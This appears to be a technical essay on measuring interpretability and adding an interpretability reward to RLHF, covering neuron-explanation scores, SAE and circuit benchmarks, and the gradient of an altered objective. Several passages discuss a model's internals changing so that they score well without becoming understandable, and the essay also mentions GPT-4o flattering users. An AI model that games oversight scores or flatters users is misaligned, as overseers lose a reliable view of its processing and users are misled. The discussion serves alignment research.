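A score used to reward interpretability during training has to cover all of the computation that matters, because a model could have thousands of well-explained parts and do its most important work in the others. The explanations it rates have to match what the model actually computes. A high score has to mean that the explanations are useful to people, such as for predicting the model's output or catching its mistakes. The score also has to be fast enough to calculate throughout training. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests for sparse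 autoencoders with a time limit of one to two hours per autoencoder. That is quick for research, but a training run that paused for an hour at each of 100,000 steps would take more than 11 years. Each of the scores that researchers have tested so far falls short on at least one of these requirements.

### Whether people can predict a model and catch its mistakes

Simulatability is close to the definition of interpretability because it measures what a person can do with a model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants calculated the outputs of a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), first for one input and then for a changed version of it. Someone can pass this test by doing the arithmetic carefully without noticing that the model follows a bad rule.

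Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can predict a model's output also get the other benefits expected of interpretable models. In four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula that had either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both formulas gave the same rounded price, so nearly all the comparisons between groups reflect only how the model was presented.

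Write m for the model's prediction, u_m for a participant's guess at that prediction, and u_a for the participant's own estimate of the price. The two main measures were

$$\text{simulation error} = |m - u_m|, \qquad \text{deviation} = |m - u_a|$$

If a participant expects the model to predict $1.0 million, the model predicts $1.2 million, and the participant then settles on $1.1 million, the simulation error is $200,000 and the deviation is $100,000.

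People who saw the two-feature formula had the lowest simulation error, as the researchers expected. People who saw all eight coefficients had the highest, so they predicted the model less accurately than people who saw no formula. But people who saw the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than others followed the hidden eight-feature one, although on ordinary apartments most people would have done better, on average, by accepting the model's price.

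The formulas added $350,000 per bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra information kept people from noticing the odd layout. In a later experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who could see the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out the unusual layout, the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

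A developer who used simulation error as the score would therefore have picked the presentation that made people worse at catching this mistake. The finding is limited evidence about training because the participants were lay people, the models were simple sums, and a short note removed most of the effect. It is stronger evidence that a human score depends on how a model is presented as well as on the model itself. The formula I(θ) treats interpretability as a property of the weights alone, so a developer would have to specify the display, the task and the audience before the formula had a definite value. Human scores also cost far too much to use as a training objective. Participants' fees were about $3,100 for the first experiment, which compared four ways of presenting what was in effect one model.

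### Language models that explain neurons

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the human judges with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They used it to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 receives passages on which a neuron was highly active, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation such as "years".
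2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some text, and estimates the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The software calculates the correlation between the estimated and true activations.

A correlation of 1 means that the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and 0 means that there is no such relation. Correlation ignores scale, so estimates that are always half the true activation also score 1. A stricter measure, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the gold standard, puts the estimates into the network in place of the neuron's activations:

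$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x,\, n = s(x)),\; m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x,\, n = \mu),\; m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here m(x) is the network's probabilities for the next token, s(x) is the estimated activations of neuron n, and μ is the neuron's average activation. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If using the average shifts the network's predictions by 0.020 and using the estimates shifts them by 0.005, the score is 1 − 0.005/0.020 = 0.75. This calculation takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

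OpenAI's shorter announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly. It also says that the explanations cover what makes a neuron active but not what the neuron then does. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might help the model predict a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

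Gradient descent can increase this score, which is one property a training objective needs. Bills and colleagues held GPT-4's estimates fixed, adjusted weighted combinations of neurons to correlate better with them, asked for new explanations, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the combinations averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. This process searched for easily explained combinations in GPT-2 XL without changing the model.

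### What the scores missed

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each, they collected sentences containing words that fitted the explanation, and other sentences on which the neuron was active. Only 64 per cent of the words that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanations accounted for only half of the cases in which a neuron was active. These explanations' original scores were almost unrelated to their accuracy in the audit, with a correlation of −0.1.

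How Bills and colleagues chose their test passages helps explain this. The scores that Huang and colleagues audited came from ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. Suppose the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to "2000". The test reveals the error only if a random passage contains "2001". If 1 in 1,000 passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of tests, the explanation can get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

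Later comparisons also found that the choice of passages matters. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores when only random passages are used, though its features still scored higher than the alternatives. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares measures by how reliably each ranks correct explanations above wrong ones, using neurons whose correct explanations are known. One of the measures, correlation, scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling, where 1 is perfect, and 0.66 with a mixture of top and random passages.

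Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explained neurons affect the model's answers. They gave the model a sentence such as "The capital of Canada is" and replaced the activations of neurons that supposedly represent places with their activations from a sentence about another country. If the explanations were right, the model should have named the other country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words had much more effect, so influential neurons existed, but choosing neurons by their explanations had missed them.

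### Random networks with good scores

A score intended to measure understanding of what a network has learned should be low for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described each autoencoder feature, then judged whether marked words in a set of passages would activate that feature. In the largest models, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, but the smallest random models scored noticeably lower than trained ones.

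The random networks had describable features, but these mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A description such as "active on the word *cat*" is easy to get right, even if the network does nothing with the word. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, but the score did not reflect this difference.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model, then froze those parts or let them change only slightly during training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

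Researchers can still use these scores to detect large differences. In the sparse transformer experiment, Korznikov and colleagues found that a dense model with equally wide layers scored 0.667, compared with 0.866 for the sparse one, so the extra width did not explain the gain. But researchers can conclude little from a high score until they know what a random network would get.

Scores based on human labels did better in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which covers autoencoders for an image model. Measures that match features to concepts already labelled in photographs fell sharply when the researchers substituted an untrained autoencoder or random activations, and another measure, TAPAScore, fell almost to zero. No other score in the comparison passed this check. However, a score that relies on labels can only detect concepts that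 someone has labelled.

### Benchmarks for features

SAEBench has eight measures, partly because Karvonen and colleagues doubted that any single one was enough. One of them, loss recovered, measures fidelity by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H_0 is the loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.1 and 8.0, the score is 0.98. Even with a score this close to perfect, the model's predictions could be ruined on some tokens, because the extra loss of 0.1 is an average over all tokens. For example, the loss could rise by 10 on 1 token in 100 and stay the same on the rest.

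Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 autoencoders and concluded that better scores on the usual proxies do not reliably bring practical gains. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, was slightly worse at reconstructing activations from a few features but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, then audited six of the benchmark's measures. He reasoned that a good measure should give the same result when repeated, rise as an autoencoder trains, tell different autoencoders apart, and match the known truth in artificial cases. Repeating the automated interpretability test on one autoencoder gave an average score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. By his calculation, two single measurements must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Most other measures could not distinguish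 autoencoders that differed in only one setting.

A noisy measure can still work as a training objective, because gradient descent already uses noisy estimates, and their errors tend to cancel over many steps. A measure that is wrong in a consistent direction is a more serious problem. Chanin found this problem in spurious correlation removal, which tests how much less a classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as gender, when the related features are deleted. At some settings, the score fell as the autoencoder trained. On artificial data, an ideal autoencoder built from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Scores on a similar measure, targeted probe perturbation, also got worse with training, and Chanin advised researchers to stop using both measures.

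He could not check automated interpretability against known answers, because his artificial features had no meaning that a language model could describe in words. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept that people have chosen, such as a text's language. The designers of this version had increased the number of datasets from 5 to 113.

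### Benchmarks for circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025), asks how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Its central measure is

$$f(C, N) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. m measures how strongly each favours the right answer over an alternative. If m is 5 for the full model, 4 for the circuit and 1 with every component disabled, then f = 3/4.

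A circuit can also do better than the model it came from. Leaving out a component that pushes the model towards wrong answers might raise m to 6, which makes f = 1.25. Mueller and colleagues therefore defined two scores. They calculate f for circuits of many sizes, with k as the share of the model's connections that a circuit C_k may keep:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

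If a score of 1 means that a circuit matches the full model, a score of 1.25 is better than 1 under the circuit performance ratio (CPR) but is an error of 0.25 under the circuit-model distance (CMD). CMD is better suited to rewarding interpretability, because understanding a model includes understanding why it gets things wrong.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model represents a given concept. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. The best method was supervised, meaning researchers told it which concept to look for. Teams that competed on the benchmark later in 2025 improved on the original methods. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several circuit-finding methods worked well, as did letting the concept-finding methods use non-linear functions. Since the models had not changed, such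 a score partly measures the quality of the search method. A developer who used it in training would have to keep the search method fixed, or a better method would look like a more interpretable model.

### How a high average can hide an unexplained decision

A circuit score also covers only the tasks chosen for it, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has four. Averages over features can similarly hide failures to find rare features. In one experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were common.

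In a hypothetical example, a model with 1,000 components answers messages to a medical helpline, and 1 message in 1,000 describes an overdose. The explanations of 990 components score 0.95 and those of the other ten score 0.10, so the plain average is 0.94.

Now suppose a researcher deletes one component at a time and measures how far the output moves. On routine messages, deleting any of the 990 moves it by 0.01, and deleting any of the ten does nothing. On overdose messages, deleting one of the 990 moves it by 0.001, and deleting one of the ten moves it by 0.9. The researcher can use these effects as weights w_i on the explanation scores s_i:

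$$I_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For overdose messages, the 990 components have a total weight of 0.99 and the ten have a total weight of 9. The score is (0.99 × 0.95 + 9 × 0.10)/9.99, or about 0.18. The result depends heavily on which messages supply the weights:

| How the components are weighted | Score |
|---|---|
| All equally | 0.94 |
| By average effect over all messages | 0.95 |
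| By effect on overdose messages only | 0.18 |
| By effect over all messages, counting each overdose message 1,000 times | 0.57 |

Weighting by average causal effect makes the score slightly higher, because the ten components rarely do anything. The weighting helps only if it emphasises the rare cases, so the developer has to know what they are. A dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of gets no extra weight. Measuring effects by deleting components one at a time can also mislead. If either of two components can do a job alone, deleting one changes nothing, and both get a weight of zero.

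### Technical problems and choices

Better methods have already reduced the cost of scores and could reduce it further. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an openly available model, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At the lower price, explaining every feature at each of 100,000 training steps would still cost $130 million. Explaining a random 1,000 features per step would reduce this to about $87,000. But if ten of the 1.5 million features determine what the model does in the important cases, a sample of 1,000 would include at least one of them only about once in 150 steps. Sampling therefore reduces coverage of the important features unless researchers can find them first.

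Some sceptics doubt that coverage is achievable. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, describes their argument that faithful explanations become more complicated as models do, until people can no longer use them. If they are right, covering everything conflicts with being useful to people. Potts replies that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed and deterministic, and that biologists are not discouraged. He concedes that current approaches may not be enough. The comparison with biology is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that a complete explanation would be short enough to read.

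Other difficulties would remain even with unlimited computing power, because they depend on who needs to understand the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a regulator asking why someone was refused a loan may need something different from a data scientist looking for a bug. The choice of language for explanations also depends on the reader. Huang and colleagues found that over 30 per cent of GPT-4's explanations contained the phrase "related to", which can be vague. It is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. They suggested that a programming language might be more suitable, which would make the explanations precise, but only people who can program would understand them.

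Researchers also have to choose what a score is for. CPR suits someone who wants to know which parts help a model succeed, while CMD suits someone who wants to know everything the model does. In the helpline example, counting each overdose message 1,000 times is a judgement about how much overdoses matter, which no experiment can settle. If the purpose is safety, a score's ability to predict activations is weak evidence of its value. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he could not yet point to a success story for interpretability in AI safety. He gave the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered users to an extreme degree. People discovered the problem from the model's behaviour, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions, without tracing it to any circuit.

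## How RLHF could be changed to reward interpretability

Standard RLHF already has most of the parts a developer would need to train a model on human judgements of interpretability. People would make a second set of comparisons, about how understandable the model's processing is. The developer would fit a second reward model to these comparisons and add its score to the task reward. This design combines existing methods, but no published system appears to implement all of it. R3 comes closest, because Li and colleagues asked people to rate an image classifier's activation patterns instead of its answers. But R3 adjusts the classifier's prototypes directly, without reinforcement learning.

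Two methods with similar names make the reward model easier to understand, not the policy. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that scores answers using sparse features. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) built one that scores answers using named concepts.

### What the raters see

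Nobody can judge a list of billions of activations, so software has to turn them into a display. The choice of display largely determines what the training rewards.

A circuit diagram shows the parts of the network that contributed most to an answer and how they connect. Raters need training to read one, and the software may draw a circuit that does not reflect how the full model works, as happened in the tests of pruned sparse models. A developer can reduce this risk by building the model so that part of the diagram is exact. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs. Just before the step that chooses words, the model converts its activations into a set of concepts and an unlabeled remainder. Their contributions add up exactly to the model's score for each word. However, the diagram does not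 explain how the earlier layers arrived at the concepts.

Feature descriptions are easier to read. Raters see a list of the active features, each with a label or some examples, but not how the features combine. The developer can ask raters questions that have right answers instead of asking for opinions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of six image models with more than 15,000 human responses, tested in separate tasks whether people could tell where in an image a feature responds and what it represents.

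A written explanation is the easiest display to read, but the model writes it, so rewarding clarity alone would reward explanations that sound plausible, even if they are inaccurate. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict the model's behaviour. For example, a model might explain that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but an accurate explanation of it lets people predict when the model will refuse too much or too little. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a related reward, in which software changes something in the prompt and records whether the model's decision flips. The model earns the reward if its explanation mentions the factors that flip the decision and omits those that don't. Both methods compare explanations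 with the model's behaviour, not with its internals.

Any of these displays can be clear but wrong, so the developer should measure fidelity too. The developer could then multiply the ratings for clarity and fidelity instead of averaging them. If display A has a clarity of 1.0 and a fidelity of 0.3, and display B has 0.6 for both, A has the higher average (0.65 to 0.60) but B has the higher product (0.36 to 0.30). The developer could also build fidelity into the comparisons. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains the scores of reward models, tests explanations by intervention and uses the results as preference data.

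### Collecting the comparisons and fitting the score

If people compared the displays for two different answers, they might rate one display as clearer just because they preferred its answer. The developer can avoid this by showing how two versions of the model process the same answer, since software can run any answer through any version and record the activations. The dataset would also need comparisons between different answers, or the score would not reflect which answers involve clearer processing.

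Raters also have different habits, which the analysis can account for. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), people chose the more understandable of two explanations, and the statistical model included a separate baseline for each participant and each explanation. But pairwise choices may not be the best format. For R3, Li and colleagues considered comparisons and yes-or-no judgements but had most success with ratings.

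The interpretability reward model uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as an ordinary one, with activations h in place of answers:

$$P(\text{display 1 beats display 2}) = \sigma\big(I_\phi(h_1) - I_\phi(h_2)\big), \qquad h = h_\theta(x, y)$$

Here φ stands for the reward model's weights, and h_θ(x, y) for the activations of a model with weights θ as it processes prompt x and answer y. The reward model takes these activations as input, whereas people see the display based on them.

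In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that reward models can pick up labelling artefacts and unintended biases from large, noisy datasets. An interpretability reward model might learn that raters like diagrams with few boxes, or features with familiar names. A reward model built from named concepts could make such biases visible. Laguna and colleagues' method also chooses which concept labels to collect next by how informative they are expected to be, which would help when each label takes an expert several minutes.

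### The altered objective

Let R(x, y) be the task reward and I(x, y, θ) the interpretability score. The altered RLHF objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y) + \lambda\, I(x,y,\theta)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Suppose answer A has a task reward of 1.0 and an interpretability score of 0.2, and answer B scores 0.8 and 0.7. If the interpretability score is weighted by λ, their total rewards are 1.0 + 0.2λ and 0.8 + 0.7λ, so B has the higher total only when λ exceeds 0.4. At λ = 0.5, the totals are 1.10 for A and 1.15 for B.

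The KL term holds the policy near the reference model, so the policy can still choose A when B has the higher total. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, β is 0.1 and the scores stay fixed, the best policy chooses B 12 per cent of the time at λ = 0, 62 per cent at λ = 0.5 and 95 per cent at λ = 1.

The right λ also depends on how consistent the raters are. The Bradley–Terry formula spreads scores further apart when raters' choices are more predictable. If raters agree more about clarity than about answer quality, the same λ gives interpretability more influence.

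Training might also rearrange the network so that it still writes A, but with processing that scores 0.7. At λ = 0.5, the total would be 1.35, higher than the original total for either A or B. Whether training can reach this outcome depends on the gradient.

### Choosing different answers or changing the internals

For a single prompt, and leaving out the KL term, the objective is a sum over possible answers:

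$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big[R(x,y) + \lambda\, I(x,y,\theta)\big]$$

The weights θ appear twice, in the probability of each answer and in its interpretability score. The product rule therefore gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big[R + \lambda I\big] + \lambda \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla I$$

Because ∇π = π∇log π, both sums are averages over answers that the policy samples:

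$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(R + \lambda I)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{selection term}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla I(x,y,\theta)\big]}_{\text{direct term}}$$

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general form of this gradient rule for any case where the same parameters affect both what the software samples and how it scores the sample. In standard RLHF, the gradient has no term for the parameters' direct effect on the score, because the task reward depends only on the text.

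The selection term makes answers with high totals more probable. The direct term changes the network so that the same answer gets a higher interpretability score. For example, suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, a and b. The model chooses answer A over answer B with probability σ(a), while b affects only the internals, and each unit of b raises both answers' interpretability scores by one unit. With the scores above, λ = 0.5 and even odds, the selection term for a is 0.25 × (1.10 − 1.15) = −0.0125, which makes B slightly more likely. The selection term for b is zero because b doesn't affect the probability of either answer. The direct term for b is 0.5, so only the direct term improves the internals.

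In a real network, most weights affect both the answers and the internals. But some combinations of weight changes leave every output the same, and the selection term is zero for all of them.

At any one checkpoint (a saved version of the model during training), the prompt, the answer and the weights normally determine a transformer's activations. The same answer to the same prompt therefore gets the same score, so the selection term can only favour some texts over others. This could still be useful, because a model that writes out a long multiplication probably does less hidden work per word than one that states the result at once. It could also do harm by favouring short or bland answers that take little processing.

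If every answer from a checkpoint scored 0.6, the interpretability score would contribute nothing to the selection term, because the average of ∇log π is zero. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that the gradient is small whenever rewards vary little between answers. If interpretability varies mostly between networks rather than between answers from the same network, the score will contribute little to the selection term.

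### Getting a usable direct term

The direct term needs the derivative of the score, which rules out using people's ratings as they stand. Some computed penalties do have a derivative, including those that Plumb and colleagues designed for local explanations. So does a neural reward model, as long as it reads the activations:

$$\nabla_\theta I = \frac{\partial I_\phi}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}$$

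If the reward model took the finished diagram as input instead, this chain would usually break where the software selects which boxes to draw.

A developer could avoid computing derivatives by adding random noise to the weights, scoring the resulting models, and moving the weights towards the versions that scored well. This works even if the score changes in jumps, because it needs only the score's value for each sample. However, Schulman and colleagues warn that the noise in gradient estimates made by sampling often grows in proportion to the number of sampled quantities. For a model with billions of weights, the method would probably need far more ratings than people could provide.

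Ordinary reinforcement learning software treats the reward as a plain number. A developer who just added λI to the reward would therefore get the selection term and no direct term, probably without any error message. The KL penalty doesn't have this problem, even though the policy appears in it twice as well. Its gradient is

$$\nabla D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

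and the last expectation is zero. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe a number of open-source projects that made the opposite mistake. They differentiated an estimate of the KL divergence directly, which leaves out the part that comes from sampling. With the simplest estimate, all that remains is the part that averages to zero, so the penalty has no restraining effect. An interpretability score needs both parts, because its direct term is generally not zero.

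*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the important question is whether the gradient reaches the part of the model that the scoring system inspects, and that the kind of system matters little. The gradient from the direct term does reach that part, and it can make the internals easier to understand or merely easier to rate highly.

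### What the KL term leaves free

The KL term depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to texts, so the direct term can change the model's internals without increasing the KL penalty, as long as those probabilities stay the same.

Several experiments show how much a network's internals can vary without changing its output. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), a random walk through the weights of a two-layer linear network continuously changed its hidden activations while the output stayed the same. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an "imposter" network that draws the same picture of a skull as a well-organised network, although its internals are completely different. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes a loop of four noisy units and a chain without loops that respond identically at a chosen delay. Repeated tests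 of the output at that delay can never distinguish the two, but recording one internal unit for about 17 trials is enough to identify which is which with odds of 20 to 1.

Those are small, deliberately constructed cases. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) finds that networks that reached similar accuracy after different training histories still had different internal representations. However, the networks' predictions also differed on about 3 per cent of examples, so part of the internal difference may reflect different behaviour.

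There are mathematical limits to how much two models with the same behaviour can differ internally. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, their final-layer activations are related by an invertible affine map, which can stretch, rotate and shift them. But such a map can still mix readable neurons into unreadable ones, and the result does not cover earlier layers.

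This freedom makes it possible to improve interpretability without changing the answers, but it also weakens a safeguard. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a flawed reward by limiting how far the policy can move, but doesn't fix the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training omits the penalty. The KL penalty offers even less protection against a flawed interpretability score, because the model's internals can change a lot while its outputs stay the same. The developer could also penalize changes in the activations, but this would keep them close to those of the opaque model that training was supposed to improve.

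### Reward models that go out of date

Ordinary reward models also become less reliable as the policy changes, but the words they score keep their meanings, whereas the meanings of activations may change. A neuron that responds to legal terms at step 1,000 could respond to food at step 5,000, with other neurons now responding to legal terms. A reward model that still treats the original neuron as a sign of legal reasoning would then misjudge the network, even if the network's answers had barely changed.

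*Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024) proposes pausing RLHF to refit the reward model on the existing preference pairs that most resemble the policy's current answers. This would be harder when rewarding interpretability, because even though the developer could run the old texts through the new model, people would have to judge the new displays.

Another option is to have a frozen copy of the original model read each answer, and to score the copy's activations. The reward model would then always receive the kind of activations it was trained on. But the score would no longer depend directly on the weights of the model in training, so the direct term would vanish. The developer would be rewarding answers that the original model processes in an interpretable way, and the model in training could become as opaque as before.

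### Comparing ways to apply the score

Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps and samples 8,000 answers at each. If people spent 30 seconds on each answer, rating all 8 million would take about 67,000 hours. Scoring every answer therefore requires software, with scores based on comparisons that people supply. These scores give training a signal at every step. If the developer uses the direct term as well, each step can also change the internals. But errors in the scores affect every step too, and the developer may not notice them until people next check.

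People could instead review whole checkpoints. Twenty reviews of 200 displays each, at five minutes per display, would take about 333 hours. Reviewers would also have time to investigate anything odd and test rare situations. One forum commenter proposed a version in which the system periodically checks its current best model with people and learns a different one if that model is too hard to interpret. Byrnes describes an extreme case in which a team pauses the model after every forward pass (one run of an input through the network) and spends a week examining its activations, but he notes that training would take far too long.

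A checkpoint score is the same for every answer from that checkpoint, so adding it to the reward has no effect on the selection term, and human reviews provide no derivative for the direct term. The score can only help the developer choose between versions. For example, a developer could train four branches from the same starting point and keep the one with the highest total of task reward plus λ times checkpoint score. Suppose the task rewards are 0.80, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.78, and the checkpoint scores are 0.40, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.65. At λ = 0.1, the second branch wins with a total of 0.85. This method needs about four times as much compute, and it works only if the branches differ in interpretability. The experiment on networks with different training histories makes it plausible that branches will differ internally, but it did not measure whether people found some networks easier to understand.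 Having few candidates limits both misleading gains and real ones, as in the search among ready-made decision trees.

AI raters could judge every answer at a much lower cost than people. *Self-CTRL* allows the outside simulator to be a person or a piece of code. AI raters don't have to be powerful. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave weaker models progressively longer opening sections of a stronger model's written reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. A developer could run a similar test with descriptions of internals. The risk is that AI raters will understand displays that people can't, such as a diagram with 5,000 boxes, and that training will then favour internals that suit AI readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human users and AI judges on the same kind of task, and a developer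 would need to do the same throughout training. If the human results were never used in the reward, they would also be an independent check on it.

A developer who needs a model to be understandable enough, rather than as understandable as possible, could set a minimum score c in place of a fixed λ:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[I] \ge c$$

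One way to do this is to adjust λ during training, raising it while the average score is below c and lowering it, to no less than zero, while the average is above c:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - \bar I)\big)$$

Here Ī is the current average score and η sets how quickly λ changes. With c = 0.6, Ī = 0.5 and η = 0.5, λ rises by 0.05. Once the model scores comfortably above the minimum, the pressure to score higher fades, which also reduces the incentive to exploit errors in the score.

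An average can hide bad cases, so the developer could instead reject each answer that scores below the minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, answer A in the earlier example would be rejected, whatever its task reward. But if nearly every answer is rejected at the start, the model has almost nothing to learn from. A minimum also needs a scale with a fixed zero, and the Bradley–Terry formula determines only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged but put every answer above any reasonable minimum. People would have to anchor the scale, for instance by rating a fixed set of reference displays as acceptable or unacceptable.

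### Whether interpretable models would be cheaper to distil

A developer may refuse to use these methods if they make its model worse than rival models, but one advocate of training for interpretability has argued that such training could give developers a commercial advantage. Companies often use distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", because small models are cheaper to run. If the teacher's internals were simpler, students might learn more from it, and the company could sell better small models at the same price.

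The most common kinds of distillation train the student only on the teacher's outputs. If two teachers give the same outputs with the same probabilities, their students learn from identical data, even if one teacher is easier to interpret. The argument therefore holds only if students also learn from the teacher's internals, or if interpretability training makes the outputs better teaching material. The advocate meant the first, and proposed training the large model so that other systems could use its internal representations. Some methods already train students to imitate a teacher's intermediate layers, according to *Sparse Teachers Can Be Dense with Knowledge* (2022).

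Experiments with pruned teachers partly support the claim. *PrUE* (2022) pruned image classifiers by removing weights, then distilled them into a much smaller network. Some pruned teachers produced better students even though pruning had made the teachers less accurate. But the paper attributes this to the teachers' less confident predictions, which are part of the output. *Prune Your Model Before Distill It* (2021) gives a similar explanation, that a pruned teacher spreads its probabilities more smoothly over the possible answers and so discourages overfitting. Neither explanation requires the teacher's internals to be easier to understand.

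The evidence from written reasoning is stronger, but it also concerns outputs. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that a student model completed 41.5 per cent of website tasks when trained on its teacher's full reasoning, and 33.6 per cent when the researchers removed the reasoning. A student whose teacher had a larger thinking budget completed only 24.4 per cent. The researchers suspected that this teacher did more of its reasoning out of view and showed only summaries.

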